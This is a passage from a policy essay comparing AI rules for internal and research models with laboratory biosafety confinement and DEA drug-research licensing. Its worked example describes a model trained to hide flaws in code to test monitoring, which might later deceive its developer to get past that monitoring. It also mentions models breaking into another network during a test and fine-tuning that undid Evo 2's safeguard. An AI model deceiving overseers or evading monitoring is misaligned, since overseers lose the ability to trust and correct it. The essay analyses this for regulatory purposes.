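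Pistillo replies that staff can do little with a bare model, so companies nearly always build it into a system first. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service has also placed the model on the market, so the duties for models apply. For the most capable models, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists these duties as evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Without the rule in Recital 97, the Act could cover a company's weaker internal systems but not its strongest ones.

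But Recital 97 also says that the duties for models do not apply when a model is used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this in a footnote but does not respond to it. A model that sorts the company's invoices would easily qualify. One that writes code for the company's public chatbot probably wouldn't, because customers depend on the result. A model that runs experiments for next year's product is a less clear case.

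Each side also relies on a recital, which explains a law but cannot override its articles. Pistillo uses this principle to reject a broad research exemption that Recital 109 seems to offer. A court could apply the same principle against Pistillo by holding that Recital 97 cannot extend "placing on the market" to a model that never left the company. Pistillo's reading still seems better for a system that does much of a company's main work, but a developer could make a respectable case against it.

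The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). In September, Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, still wrote only that models never released publicly "may" fall under the Act, and warned companies not to assume that such models are exempt. The enforcement case reported in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) may settle the question.

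The EU also amended the Act in July 2026, after Pistillo wrote. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the main changes include later deadlines for high-risk systems, new bans on sexual deepfakes and more support for supervised trials.

### California, New York and the federal bill

California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use and has no general exemption for research. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 1 January 2026, except for some provisions that follow a year later. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework that covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and explains how they secure unreleased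 weights.

A developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party. A large developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summary is confidential. According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill took internal-use assessments out of the public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

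New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act copies much of California's law. The EU's more detailed requirements are in a Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily to show how they will meet their duties for general-purpose models.

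| Law | What large developers must tell the authorities about internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for companies that signed the Code | A general safety framework, and a detailed report once the model counts as on the market | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | A summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | 15 days |
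| New York RAISE Act | The same summary, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule | 72 hours |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts academic research on AI models at the state's accredited universities, as well as the Empire AI consortium. The exemption depends on who does the research, so a company that ran the same experiment as a university would not be exempt, even if its building were more secure.

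Kwon and Casper find three gaps in these laws: it is unclear which internal uses they cover, assessments quickly go out of date, and regulators can't see what companies have.

Both states' laws require developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company. Their coverage is unclear largely because neither defines "extensively", which could refer to how many staff use the model, for how many hours, or how much the company relies on the results.

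The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has a different problem, a gap in enforcement for internal use. As written, it would cover anyone developing advanced AI for use in interstate commerce and let officials request code, training data and weights. But the bill went to a Senate committee, and CSIS, in a comparison that runs to June 2026, still describes the United States as having no federal framework.

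Assessments go out of date because companies decide which changes to a model are large enough to matter. Suppose a company reassesses a model only after an update that raises its score on a hacking test by more than 5 per cent. Twenty updates that each raise the score by 2 per cent would raise it by 49 per cent in total without triggering a reassessment. If the company had to compare each version with the last one it assessed, the third update would trigger a reassessment. Neither state requires this comparison. The EU Code is somewhat better because it names events that call for an updated report, such as giving a model more tools, but the company still judges whether a change is material.

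The lack of information may be the hardest gap to close. Officials could use the federal bill's power to request weights only if they knew which company to ask. New York will require large developers to file a statement identifying themselves, but not their internal models. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company covered. California has no such register. Both states receive summaries rather than test results, and Kwon and Casper find that neither law provides an independent way to verify them. California legislators added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 and then removed it, according to CSIS, but Illinois kept it in SB 315, a similar bill approved in 2026.

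California's definition of a "critical safety incident" also leaves a lot out. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if someone is killed or injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get past controls can count without any injury, but not during a test designed to produce that behaviour. If a model broke into another company's network during a test, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, and nobody was hurt, the developer might not have to report it. The EU Code gives its signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone is injured.

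### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a regulator relaxes named rules for a limited time. It resembles an exchange of promised limits on use for lighter regulation more than a research exemption does, because the company and the regulator agree on terms before the trial starts.

To test an AI system in a regulatory sandbox under Article 57 of the AI Act, a company agrees a plan with a national authority. If it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, it faces no fines under the Act for breaches during the trial. It must still compensate anyone it harms, and the authority can stop the trial if the risks become unmanageable. FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act Gets First Major Update* reports that the provisional agreement on the 2026 amendments gave member states until 2 August 2027 to set up at least one sandbox, a year later than planned.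 Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* reports that provisions widening access to sandboxes and real-world tests have applied since August 2026.

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 came even closer to exchanging lighter regulation for limits on use. It let a company sign an agreement with a state office that limited the number, type and location of its technology's users. In return, the company could get lower fines, or time to correct a violation before any penalty. The agreement's first term was 12 months.

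Both schemes suit products whose failures are small and reversible. A sandbox for a hazardous model should relax reporting or licensing rules but keep the security rules in place, because a cap on users does not prevent theft. A developer that can plausibly claim the research exemption in Article 2(6) without seeking approval also has little reason to join the European scheme and accept supervision in return for protection from fines.

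### One model, from experiment to loan

Suppose a large developer has offices in San Francisco and Dublin. Its safety team takes a commercial model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and trains it further to hide flaws in the code it writes. The team wants to know whether its monitoring would catch the flaws.

In the EU, Article 2(8) exempts the training and Article 2(6) probably exempts the tests. The original model was commercial, but Pistillo thinks the latter exemption could apply if either the model or the system around it was built specially for science. The company takes on no duties and tells nobody about the experiment. In California, the law applies to the experimental model from the start, because it adds the computing used for the original training to that used for any later fine-tuning. The company's safety framework, including its measures for securing weights, applies to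 the model. The model's deception is not a reportable incident, since the experiment was designed to produce it. The state would learn of the experiment only if the company mentioned it in a summary.

When the experiment ends, the team trains the flaw out of the model and keeps it because it writes excellent code. The model's purpose has arguably changed already, but neither law requires the company to record the change.

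A few months later, engineers in both offices are using the model every day. Science is no longer its sole purpose, so Article 2(6) no longer applies. On Pistillo's reading, the company has put a system into service in Dublin and placed the model on the market, and must now evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. If the company has signed the Code, it must also send the EU's AI Office a detailed report. But its lawyers may decide that writing code is a purely internal process. The AI Office would then have only the general framework and no reason to ask about this model.

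California's SB 53 requires the company to review the risks once internal use becomes extensive, and to send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of them. If the training didn't fully remove the flaw and the model starts deceiving the company to get past its monitoring, the company must report this within 15 days of discovering it, provided the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The engineers who read the code are the most likely to notice, but SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves managing such risks. Most programmers would fall outside them, and legislators removed contractors from the bill.

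Finally, the company lends the model to a software firm in Berlin. Supplying a model for business use in the EU counts as making it available on the market, even if the firm pays nothing, so the argument about internal processes no longer works. The AI Office should now receive the detailed report. In California, the loan counts as deployment, and the company must publish a report on the model by the time the loan begins, unless the loan's "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate the model. A partner that both tests the model and uses it to write its own software would be a difficult case, and the company would be the first to decide whether the exception applies.

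Nobody outside the company is guaranteed to hear about the model until the loan, and even then the Californian report doesn't have to include the fact that the company once trained it to hide flaws. The riskier change came earlier, when engineers started to rely on the model. Regulators could find out about that change if developers had to notify them before putting any exempt research model to another use. The company would have to file one short form, which would give inspectors a date from which they could start asking questions.

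## Whether confinement holds: the record of biosafety laboratories

The closest historical case of the exchange began in 1974, when biologists offered to confine a new kind of experiment. Nobody signed an agreement, but Congress never passed a law to regulate the work. In the fifty years since, laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have practiced confinement, which biologists call containment, and it has sometimes failed.

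### The pause and the Asilomar meeting

Recombinant DNA work joins DNA from different organisms and puts the result into a living cell, which copies it. In the early 1970s the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and give people cancer, so Berg dropped the final step of putting the DNA into *E. coli*.

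In July 1974, Berg and other leading researchers published a letter asking scientists to pause two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes new to their species, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on. Scientists around the world observed the pause, although nobody could enforce it.

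About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume experiments they had stopped because the hazard was unknown. They could not measure the hazard without doing the experiments. *Trust in Science* describes confinement as their solution, since it let them study the risk while limiting the damage from a mistake. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, the meeting adopted the principles that confinement should be an essential part of an experiment's design and that its effectiveness should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

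The participants sorted experiments into four levels of risk and assigned precautions to each. Some precautions were physical, such as restricted entry and rooms kept at low pressure so that air flows in rather than out. Others were biological. Time's *Doomsday* describes strains of *E. coli* so disabled that they could live only in a test tube. The participants also ruled out some experiments, including copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, because no laboratory of the day could contain them well enough.

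The effects of the two kinds of barrier multiply. Suppose a spill involves a billion bacteria, the room lets out one in 1,000 of them, and one in 100 million can survive outside. The expected number of survivors is then 0.01, compared with a million for an ordinary strain in the same room. But this calculation holds only if the barriers fail independently, and they may not, because a technician who picks up the wrong strain in a hurry may also forget to close the door.

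### Guidelines instead of a law

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed guidelines. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that other federal agencies adopted them and that most companies complied, though no law required them to.

Members of Congress tried to close this gap. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act* describes a House bill that would have extended the safety requirements to all public and private work for two years. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts it among at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979. None became law. Some members wanted strong penalties, while others trusted scientists to regulate themselves or preferred to leave the matter to local governments.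 The Harvard Crimson reported that the House bill would have overridden local rules, whereas Senator Edward Kennedy, who sponsored the Senate bill, wanted to let towns set stricter ones.

Scientists also lobbied. The House committee's chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement bill, although the committee later adopted a different text. In June 1977, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, 137 delegates at a research conference signed a letter opposing Kennedy's bill. Self-restraint helped to prevent a law, but so did lobbying and a dispute over federal power that had little to do with laboratories' conduct.

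Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted to stop recombinant DNA research at Harvard and warned that something might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend experiments at the second-highest level of physical confinement while an eight-member citizens' board studied the question. In February 1977 the city council overrode Vellucci and passed a law that let the work resume under rules that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's.

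Critics thought the scientists had used safety rules to keep the public out. Kennedy complained that they were making public policy in private, and Time quoted another critic who compared them to arsonists forming a fire brigade. The organisers of Asilomar had also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, so the meeting covered how to do the work safely but hardly discussed its purpose. Twenty years later Berg and Maxine Singer, another organiser, wrote that scientists had avoided restrictive legislation by being open about the risks and agreeing on how to handle them. So the organisers and their critics largely agreed about the effect. The critics seem right about the process. Their best evidence is Cambridge, where residents heard the arguments and reached nearly the same rules as the experts, which suggests that a public decision need not have hindered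 the scientists much.

By April 1977, according to Reason, several originators of the NIH guidelines had concluded that they had vastly overstated the danger. A scientific report published in March 1978 described the hazard to the general community as too small to matter in practice. NIH began to relax its guidelines later that year, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed only basic precautions. The evidence supported these changes, though a young biotechnology industry was also pressing for them.

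### Why the arrangement lasted

The guidelines had force because NIH made compliance a condition of its grants, which few universities could afford to lose. In 1974 almost nobody had a product to sell, and the work was concentrated in a few laboratories whose scientists knew one another and wanted to publish their results, so it was hard to profit from breaking the rules in secret.

Asilomar's good reputation, however, is mostly due to the hazard proving smaller than feared. If the bacteria were harmless, even poor confinement would not have led to disaster. Asilomar is good evidence that researchers will accept a temporary pause, and that a regulator can start with strict rules and relax them as it learns more, but it is very weak evidence that confinement works against something dangerous. Laboratories that handle known pathogens are a much better test of that.

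### Leniency that depends on confinement

Modern laboratories still match confinement to risk, using four biosafety levels. Level 1 is an ordinary laboratory with open benches, for microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill. Level 2 restricts access and adds cabinets with filtered air for work that might create a spray. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in, so air flows inwards and staff enter through two sets of doors. At level 4, for the deadliest microbes, staff wear sealed suits with their own air supply or handle the microbes inside sealed cabinets.

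The European Union comes closest to writing the exchange into law. One directive covers the contained use of genetically modified microbes (2009/41/EC), and another covers the deliberate release of modified organisms (2001/18/EC). A laboratory assesses the risk of its contained work and assigns it to one of four classes. Once the laboratory has notified the authorities of its premises, it can start work of negligible risk without further notice. It must notify them of low-risk work and get written consent for anything riskier. To test the organism in a field later, it must apply under the second directive with a new assessment of the risk to the environment.

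The lighter treatment therefore applies only while the organism stays confined to the building. The research exemption in the EU's AI Act has no such condition.

The United States has no general law on laboratory safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024), which describes a mixture of law, guidance and self-governance. The strictest part covers "select agents", a list of dangerous microbes and toxins that includes anthrax, Ebola virus and ricin. The Federal Select Agent Program explains in its 2024 annual report how a laboratory gets permission to hold them:

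1. It registers its rooms, its staff, the agents it wants and the work it plans.
2. The FBI checks each person's records, and repeats the check every three years.
3. Inspectors visit before the programme issues a certificate, and may later return unannounced.
4. The laboratory must get approval before it changes its work or transfers an agent, and must immediately report any theft, loss or release.

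At the end of 2024 the programme covered 230 organisations and 8,902 approved people. That year it carried out 196 inspections and approved 551 changes to the laboratories' stated work objectives or the attached documents.

The programme suspended or revoked no registrations in 2024. This may be because the laboratories behaved well or because the programme rarely punishes them, and the annual figures don't show which. When the programme finds serious faults, it prefers to agree a plan for correcting them, and it can suspend or revoke the registration if the laboratory does not comply.

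### Counting infections and escapes

A 2024 review in *The Lancet Microbe* searched journals and news reports from 2000 to 2021 and found 309 people with laboratory infections, eight of whom died. It also found 16 escapes of microbes. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, which summarises the review, attributes 69.3 per cent of the incidents to procedural errors by staff. Three quarters of the escapes involved microbes from the second most dangerous of four risk groups. But these counts do not give a rate, because nobody knows how many people did such work worldwide, and even the number of biosafety level 3 laboratories is uncertain.

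Releases of select agents are better documented. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* cites 639 reports of releases in the United States between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. About 10,600 people had approved access to select agents in 2010. If the number was similar in the other years, the rate was about 1.5 infections per 10,000 people per year.

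That is a good record for the workers, but eleven infections are too few to show that onward spread is rare. Even if each one had a 20 per cent chance of spreading, there would be a 9 per cent chance that none did. The agents that laboratories most often registered in 2024 also included the bacteria that cause brucellosis and tularaemia, which seldom or never pass from person to person, so their record is a poor guide to how often a contagious virus would spread.

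The Federal Select Agent Program received 273 reports of releases in 2024. It defines "release" broadly enough to include a needlestick or a spill inside the laboratory, and none of the 273 made anyone ill or spread an agent outside. In 2023 the program received 215 reports, and one exposure led to illness.

Laboratories not registered to hold the agents, such as those in hospitals, sent 190 of the 2024 reports. They can handle a patient's sample before anyone knows what is in it. Of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment after a release, 876 were connected with these laboratories.

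The figures also depend on people reporting their own accidents. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds every earlier list incomplete, partly because people don't always do so. If laboratories had reported only one infection in five, the true American rate for 2004 to 2010 would have been about 7 per 10,000 people per year. Deaths and outbreaks are harder to conceal than mild infections, so published lists probably understate the number of accidents while overstating the share that lead to deaths or outbreaks. A rise in reports, like the one between 2023 and 2024, might mean that there were more accidents or only that people were more willing to report them.

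Experience does not seem to prevent mistakes. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha et al., 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections. Most of the people affected were highly educated and had worked with pathogens for years. Six of the nine cases involved *Salmonella* or *E. coli*, which are familiar hazards.

Small risks also add up across laboratories. Suppose each laboratory has one chance in 1,000 of an escape in any year. If 100 laboratories do the same work for 20 years, the chance of at least one escape is about 86 per cent. Whether society can accept that risk depends almost entirely on what could escape. It might accept it for a treatable bacterium that spreads slowly, but surely not for a virus that could start a pandemic.

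### The Beijing escape of 2004

The epidemic of SARS, a severe and often fatal lung disease, ended in July 2003. Over the following months the virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and China. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* counts six escapes, four of them from the same level 3 laboratory in China. (It dates them all to 2003, but the Chinese infections came to light in 2004.)

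Researchers at a virology institute in Beijing had treated samples of the virus to make it harmless, then used them in an ordinary laboratory. The treatment had not worked, and they had not tested it properly. A graduate student fell ill in late March and travelled home by train to Anhui province, where her mother, a doctor, caught the virus while looking after her and died. The student also infected a nurse in a Beijing hospital, who passed the virus to five more people. A second researcher caught it separately at the institute. The student had been ill for about four weeks by the time officials announced a suspected case.

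That outbreak had nine known cases. Health workers stopped it by tracing and isolating contacts, much as they had stopped the epidemic the year before. The level 3 laboratory's doors and airflow made no difference because the researchers had taken the virus out of the laboratory, believing it was dead.

American scientists made a similar mistake ten years later. In June 2014 staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) believed they had killed some anthrax bacteria and sent them to laboratories with weaker precautions. The agency also disclosed that it had shipped samples contaminated with dangerous bird flu. The CDC helps to run the select agent programme, which was then eleven years old, and had to inspect other laboratories' confinement. Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies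 for Congress, afterwards described oversight of high-containment laboratories as fragmented and self-policing.

### How the United States withdrew its permission

Those lapses added to an existing argument about *gain-of-function* research, which gives a microbe a new ability, such as spreading more easily. In 2011 two teams had made bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters hope such work will help them recognise dangerous mutations early, while opponents fear it could cause the kind of pandemic it is meant to prevent. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS, a virus related to SARS.

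The US government lifted its pause on funding certain gain-of-function research in December 2017. Under the new framework, officials reviewed proposals one at a time and could fund a risky experiment if its benefits justified the danger and the laboratory could do it safely. Good confinement was therefore one condition of funding. A 2024 policy would have widened the review, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and write stricter rules.

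*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, bars federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow. The outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily, making it resist treatment, reviving an extinct one and creating mirror organisms. Scientists may still do work that might lead to one of these outcomes, but only after an independent federal body reviews it and recommends that it go ahead.

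Applicants must submit a plan for keeping the experiment within what the policy permits. The policy states that this is "not a plan on how to allow" the prohibited work, so applicants can no longer get permission for that work by using a better laboratory. If a project unexpectedly turns into prohibited work, its leader must stop and notify the funder within 24 hours.

Researchers must also certify in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year, and a researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This is much better than trusting applicants' own judgement, but the main sanction is still the loss of grants, as it was in 1976. The policy only "strongly encouraged" laboratories without federal funding to follow equivalent procedures, and acknowledges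 that covering all of them would require a new law.

Much of the pressure to withdraw permission came from the dispute over whether Covid-19 originated in a laboratory or in animals. The government was not responding to a laboratory's breach of the 2017 framework's conditions. A laboratory with an excellent record lost its permission along with everyone else. Firms that accept a use limit in return for leniency face the same risk, because voters and legislators may judge them by the worst accident in the industry, or by one that they only suspect.

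The stricter rules may also stop useful work. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear that vague wording will make the rules less clear. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks the policy could turn out either too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese outlet Huxiu (2026). Huxiu adds that 40 projects suspended in 2025 are still suspended, and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and can be treated. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November, and that there are fears it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

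NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), by contrast, proposes replacing the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar with a policy that covers all biological hazards but removes "red tape for low-risk research". The draft would still require reports of any incident at biosafety levels 3 and 4, including potential exposures. Imposing fewer duties on low-risk work while banning the riskiest still matches rules to estimated risk, but it is difficult to decide where a tuberculosis experiment belongs.

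### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson for AI comes from Beijing and the CDC, where confinement failed because staff wrongly decided that it was no longer needed. A developer makes a similar decision when it trains a dangerous tendency out of a research model and then gives the model to its engineers. A regulator that offers lighter rules for confined research should therefore require evidence that the tendency is gone before the model leaves confinement. That evidence will be harder to get than in biology. A technician can check whether a virus is dead by trying to grow it, but a model that behaves well in tests might still behave badly afterwards.

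Several parts of the select agent programme would also work for AI. A regulator could register hazardous models before anyone used them, approve changes of purpose, and collect reports of failures that hurt nobody. Threatening to withhold research grants would work poorly, because the leading AI companies depend on investors and customers instead. The 2026 pathogen policy barely applies to these companies, even where their work overlaps with biology. It does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign country or organisation of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the government will instead monitor the use of AI in biology.

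AI has no dependable equivalent of the disabled *E. coli* strains. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, hoping to make the model less useful for harm. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes how other researchers got around this by training the model further on 110 such viruses. The retrained model was only modestly able to identify variants of the Covid-19 virus that evade immunity, but the researchers showed that a user with the weights could undo the precaution.

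Asilomar's second principle would require developers of biological AI to match confinement to risk, but they do not do so either. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5 per cent of the tools classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The survey found no correlation between how easily a tool could be misused and how easily people could get it.

The relaxation of the rules after Asilomar is the hardest part to copy. NIH could loosen its guidelines because scientists learned that the bacteria were safer than they had feared, and the same strains stayed roughly as safe over time. AI developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones. Several years of safe use might justify relaxing the rules for one model, but would give a regulator much less reason to relax them for its successor.

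## Whether research-only permission stays research-only: drugs and diagnostic tests

Biosafety rules mostly restrict where people may handle a hazard. Other laws let people have a dangerous or unproven product if they use it only for research, which is closer to the research exemption in the EU's AI Act. Some of these laws require a licence. A researcher who wants to study heroin must tell the US government in advance who will handle it, where, in what quantity and why. Others rely mainly on a label. A company may ship an unapproved drug to a laboratory, or sell it an unapproved diagnostic test, if the package has a warning that the contents are for research only.

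### A licence to study a Schedule I drug

Schedule I is the most restricted class in US drug law. It covers drugs that the government considers open to abuse and without an accepted medical use, such as heroin, LSD and psilocybin, the active compound in "magic mushrooms". The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) licenses research on them, and calls the licence a registration. According to DEA's *Researcher's Manual* (2022) and the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, the standard process works as follows:

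1. The researcher gets permission from their institution and state. A study on people also needs approval from an ethics board and an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines.
2. The researcher sends the DEA a protocol. eCFR's *Research protocols*, the government's online text of the regulation, requires it to state the purpose, the drug and amount, the procedures, the location and the security arrangements.
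3. The FDA judges the scientific merit of the work and the researcher's qualifications. The DEA inspects the premises and checks the background of everyone who will handle the drug.
4. Once registered, the researcher orders the drug on an official numbered form. The supplier keeps the original and the researcher keeps a copy, so an inspector can compare them.
5. The researcher stores the drug securely, records what comes in and goes out, counts the stock every two years, and reports any theft or significant loss.
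6. Each year the researcher renews the registration and certifies that the protocol, drugs and amounts have not changed.

A researcher who wants to go beyond the protocol must submit a supplement, which officials review the same way as the original. A researcher who only needs more of the same drug can buy it once the DEA confirms receipt of the request, but can't use it until the FDA approves. AI laws have no such step for a research model that becomes an everyday tool.

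The line between research and product development is still hard to draw. Under the manual, making a drug at the laboratory bench counts as research. Scaling up production, testing a product's stability and developing its dosage form count as manufacturing, which needs a different registration. The DEA admits that it "cannot predict when an individual's activities may shift from researcher to manufacturer", so researchers have to notice the change themselves. But they have put their original purpose in writing, and an inspector can compare it with what they are doing now.

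### Delay and cost

The registration fee for a researcher is only $296, so the main burden is time. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids*, published in 2021, examined 28 applications to study chemical relatives of fentanyl, a powerful opioid. Once an application was complete, the median wait for an answer was 56 days, and waits ranged from 19 to 216 days. Nineteen of the 28 were requests to change an existing registration, which took longer than new applications. State and institutional approvals add to the wait, and NIH officials said getting every approval could take more than a year.

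DEA officials blamed some of the delay on applicants, 70 per cent of whom sent incomplete forms in 2019. Many left out the source of the drug or proof of their other approvals. That is a fair defence of the DEA's speed, but such a high rate probably means the form is bad. The officials accepted that the agency could explain its requirements better.

Every researcher who applied to study the fentanyl relatives got approval, and the DEA told GAO that nothing had impeded this research. But the approvals don't show how many people never applied. One researcher had no registration because his small institution couldn't help him manage the process. Research organisations said that students and junior scientists often choose substances that don't require registration. Some also described a catch-22, in which the law restricts a drug because it has no proven medical use, and the restriction makes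 a medical use harder to prove.

Psilocybin is the best example of licensing not stopping research that has enough interest and money behind it. Active registrations to study it rose from 32 in 2018 to 148 in 2022, before Congress eased the process. But the total for all Schedule I drugs was 820 in 2019 and 819 in 2022, so psilocybin research may have partly displaced work on other drugs.

GAO also interviewed four organisations that sponsor psilocybin research. One complained that it needed a separate registration for every building used in a single study. The DEA replied that moving drugs between buildings gives people a chance to steal them. Another organisation found the inventory records "not too burdensome", since laboratories keep such records anyway. The sample is small, but it seems plausible that the records, which are among the most useful things for an inspector, burden researchers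 less than the waiting does.

### The HALT Fentanyl Act

In July 2025 Congress expanded Schedule I and made it easier to do research on all the drugs in it. Its *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) permanently added all "fentanyl-related substances", which it defines by their chemical structure. A temporary order had restricted them since 2018. GAO had warned that such a definition could cover thousands of substances whose effects were unknown. All 15 that government scientists had evaluated by March 2021 were dangerous, but small chemical changes can also make an opioid harmless or medically useful, so researchers have to study these substances to learn which ones are dangerous.

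The Act lets some researchers start by sending the DEA a notice instead of waiting for it to approve a protocol. The research must be part of an FDA-supervised drug investigation, or the federal health, defence or veterans' affairs department must conduct or fund it. A researcher who already has a Schedule I or II registration can start 30 days after sending the notice. For anyone else, the DEA has 45 days to register them or begin proceedings to refuse.

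A 30-day wait would have saved a typical applicant in GAO's sample 26 days, only about 7 per cent of a process that takes a year, and the Act does not change state requirements. It would have saved the applicant who waited longest 186 days, so the bigger benefit is probably that researchers can plan.

Congress kept many of the other controls. Researchers may hold only the amount stated in the notice, and to get more they must attest that the scope of the research has not changed. Colleagues can work under one person's registration, but the DEA can suspend or revoke it for anything they do. A registered researcher who adds another drug from the same schedule no longer needs a new inspection, though the DEA may still conduct one.

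The notice route therefore removes the DEA's review of the purpose, but the purpose is still checked because another public body has already had reason to look at the research. A company's internal AI experiment usually has no outside funder and no equivalent of the FDA's review. If a regulator copied the 30-day notice for AI without that earlier review, it would mostly rely on the company's own description.

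The HALT Fentanyl Act also reclassified as research some work that the DEA's manual had classed as manufacturing in 2022. Since 2025, registered researchers may make small quantities of a drug for their study, and may develop a dosage form in order to apply for a trial in people. BrainFutures' *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), a guide for researchers, takes the permission for dosage forms to cover only the less restricted schedules. The change is sensible for small quantities, but it shows how permission for research can expand to include steps towards making a product.

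Researchers have had little chance to use the new route. The Act took effect immediately and required the government to issue detailed rules by 16 January 2026, but BrainFutures found in February that the DEA had not explained where to send a notice. Three senators who sponsored the Act asked for an explanation by 31 July, according to Senator Martin Heinrich's office (*Heinrich, Cassidy, King Press DOJ on Status of Bipartisan HALT Fentanyl Act*). DEA (2026) lists no rule on the subject among the notices from July to 4 December.

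When the government restricts a new drug, researchers already registered to study restricted drugs have an advantage over newcomers. In September 2026 the DEA proposed adding five psychedelic compounds to Schedule I. One is the active compound in luvesilocin, an experimental treatment for postnatal depression that the FDA had chosen for faster development in February. Psychedelics Today's *Weekly Psychedelic Policy Briefing* (2026) explains that people already registered for another Schedule I drug could continue their research if they applied within 90 days of the final rule taking effect. Everyone else would have to stop until the DEA registered them. A laboratory could therefore have to stop an experiment that a registered laboratory, working no more safely, could continue. This is harsh on newcomers, but the government at least knows who the registered laboratories are and can revoke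 their registrations.

Britain also requires a Home Office licence to hold a Schedule 1 drug for research. University and hospital laboratories can generally hold Schedule 2 drugs without one. Heroin is in Schedule 2 because British doctors can prescribe it, while psilocybin is in Schedule 1. A university therefore faces more licensing to study psilocybin than heroin, although heroin is much more likely to kill someone who steals it. The licensing requirement depends on whether a drug has a recognised medical use, which is a poor guide to how carefully a laboratory should guard it. A regulator would make a similar mistake with AI if it based security requirements on whether a model was on sale.

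### Drugs that leave the laboratory

The DEA's main reason for these controls is to prevent diversion, the movement of drugs from legal owners into illegal trade or use. Public evidence about diversion from research laboratories is limited. Counts of registrations and approvals don't measure it, and a careful thief who also keeps the records may go unnoticed for a long time.

In 2014 a chemist at a state drug laboratory in Amherst, Massachusetts, pleaded guilty to stealing drugs there. She had been taking them for years, including from the reference samples that the laboratory kept for comparison with seized drugs. The laboratory was allowed to have the drugs and she was allowed to handle them, so the limits on who could have access would not have stopped her, and someone else needed to count the stock.

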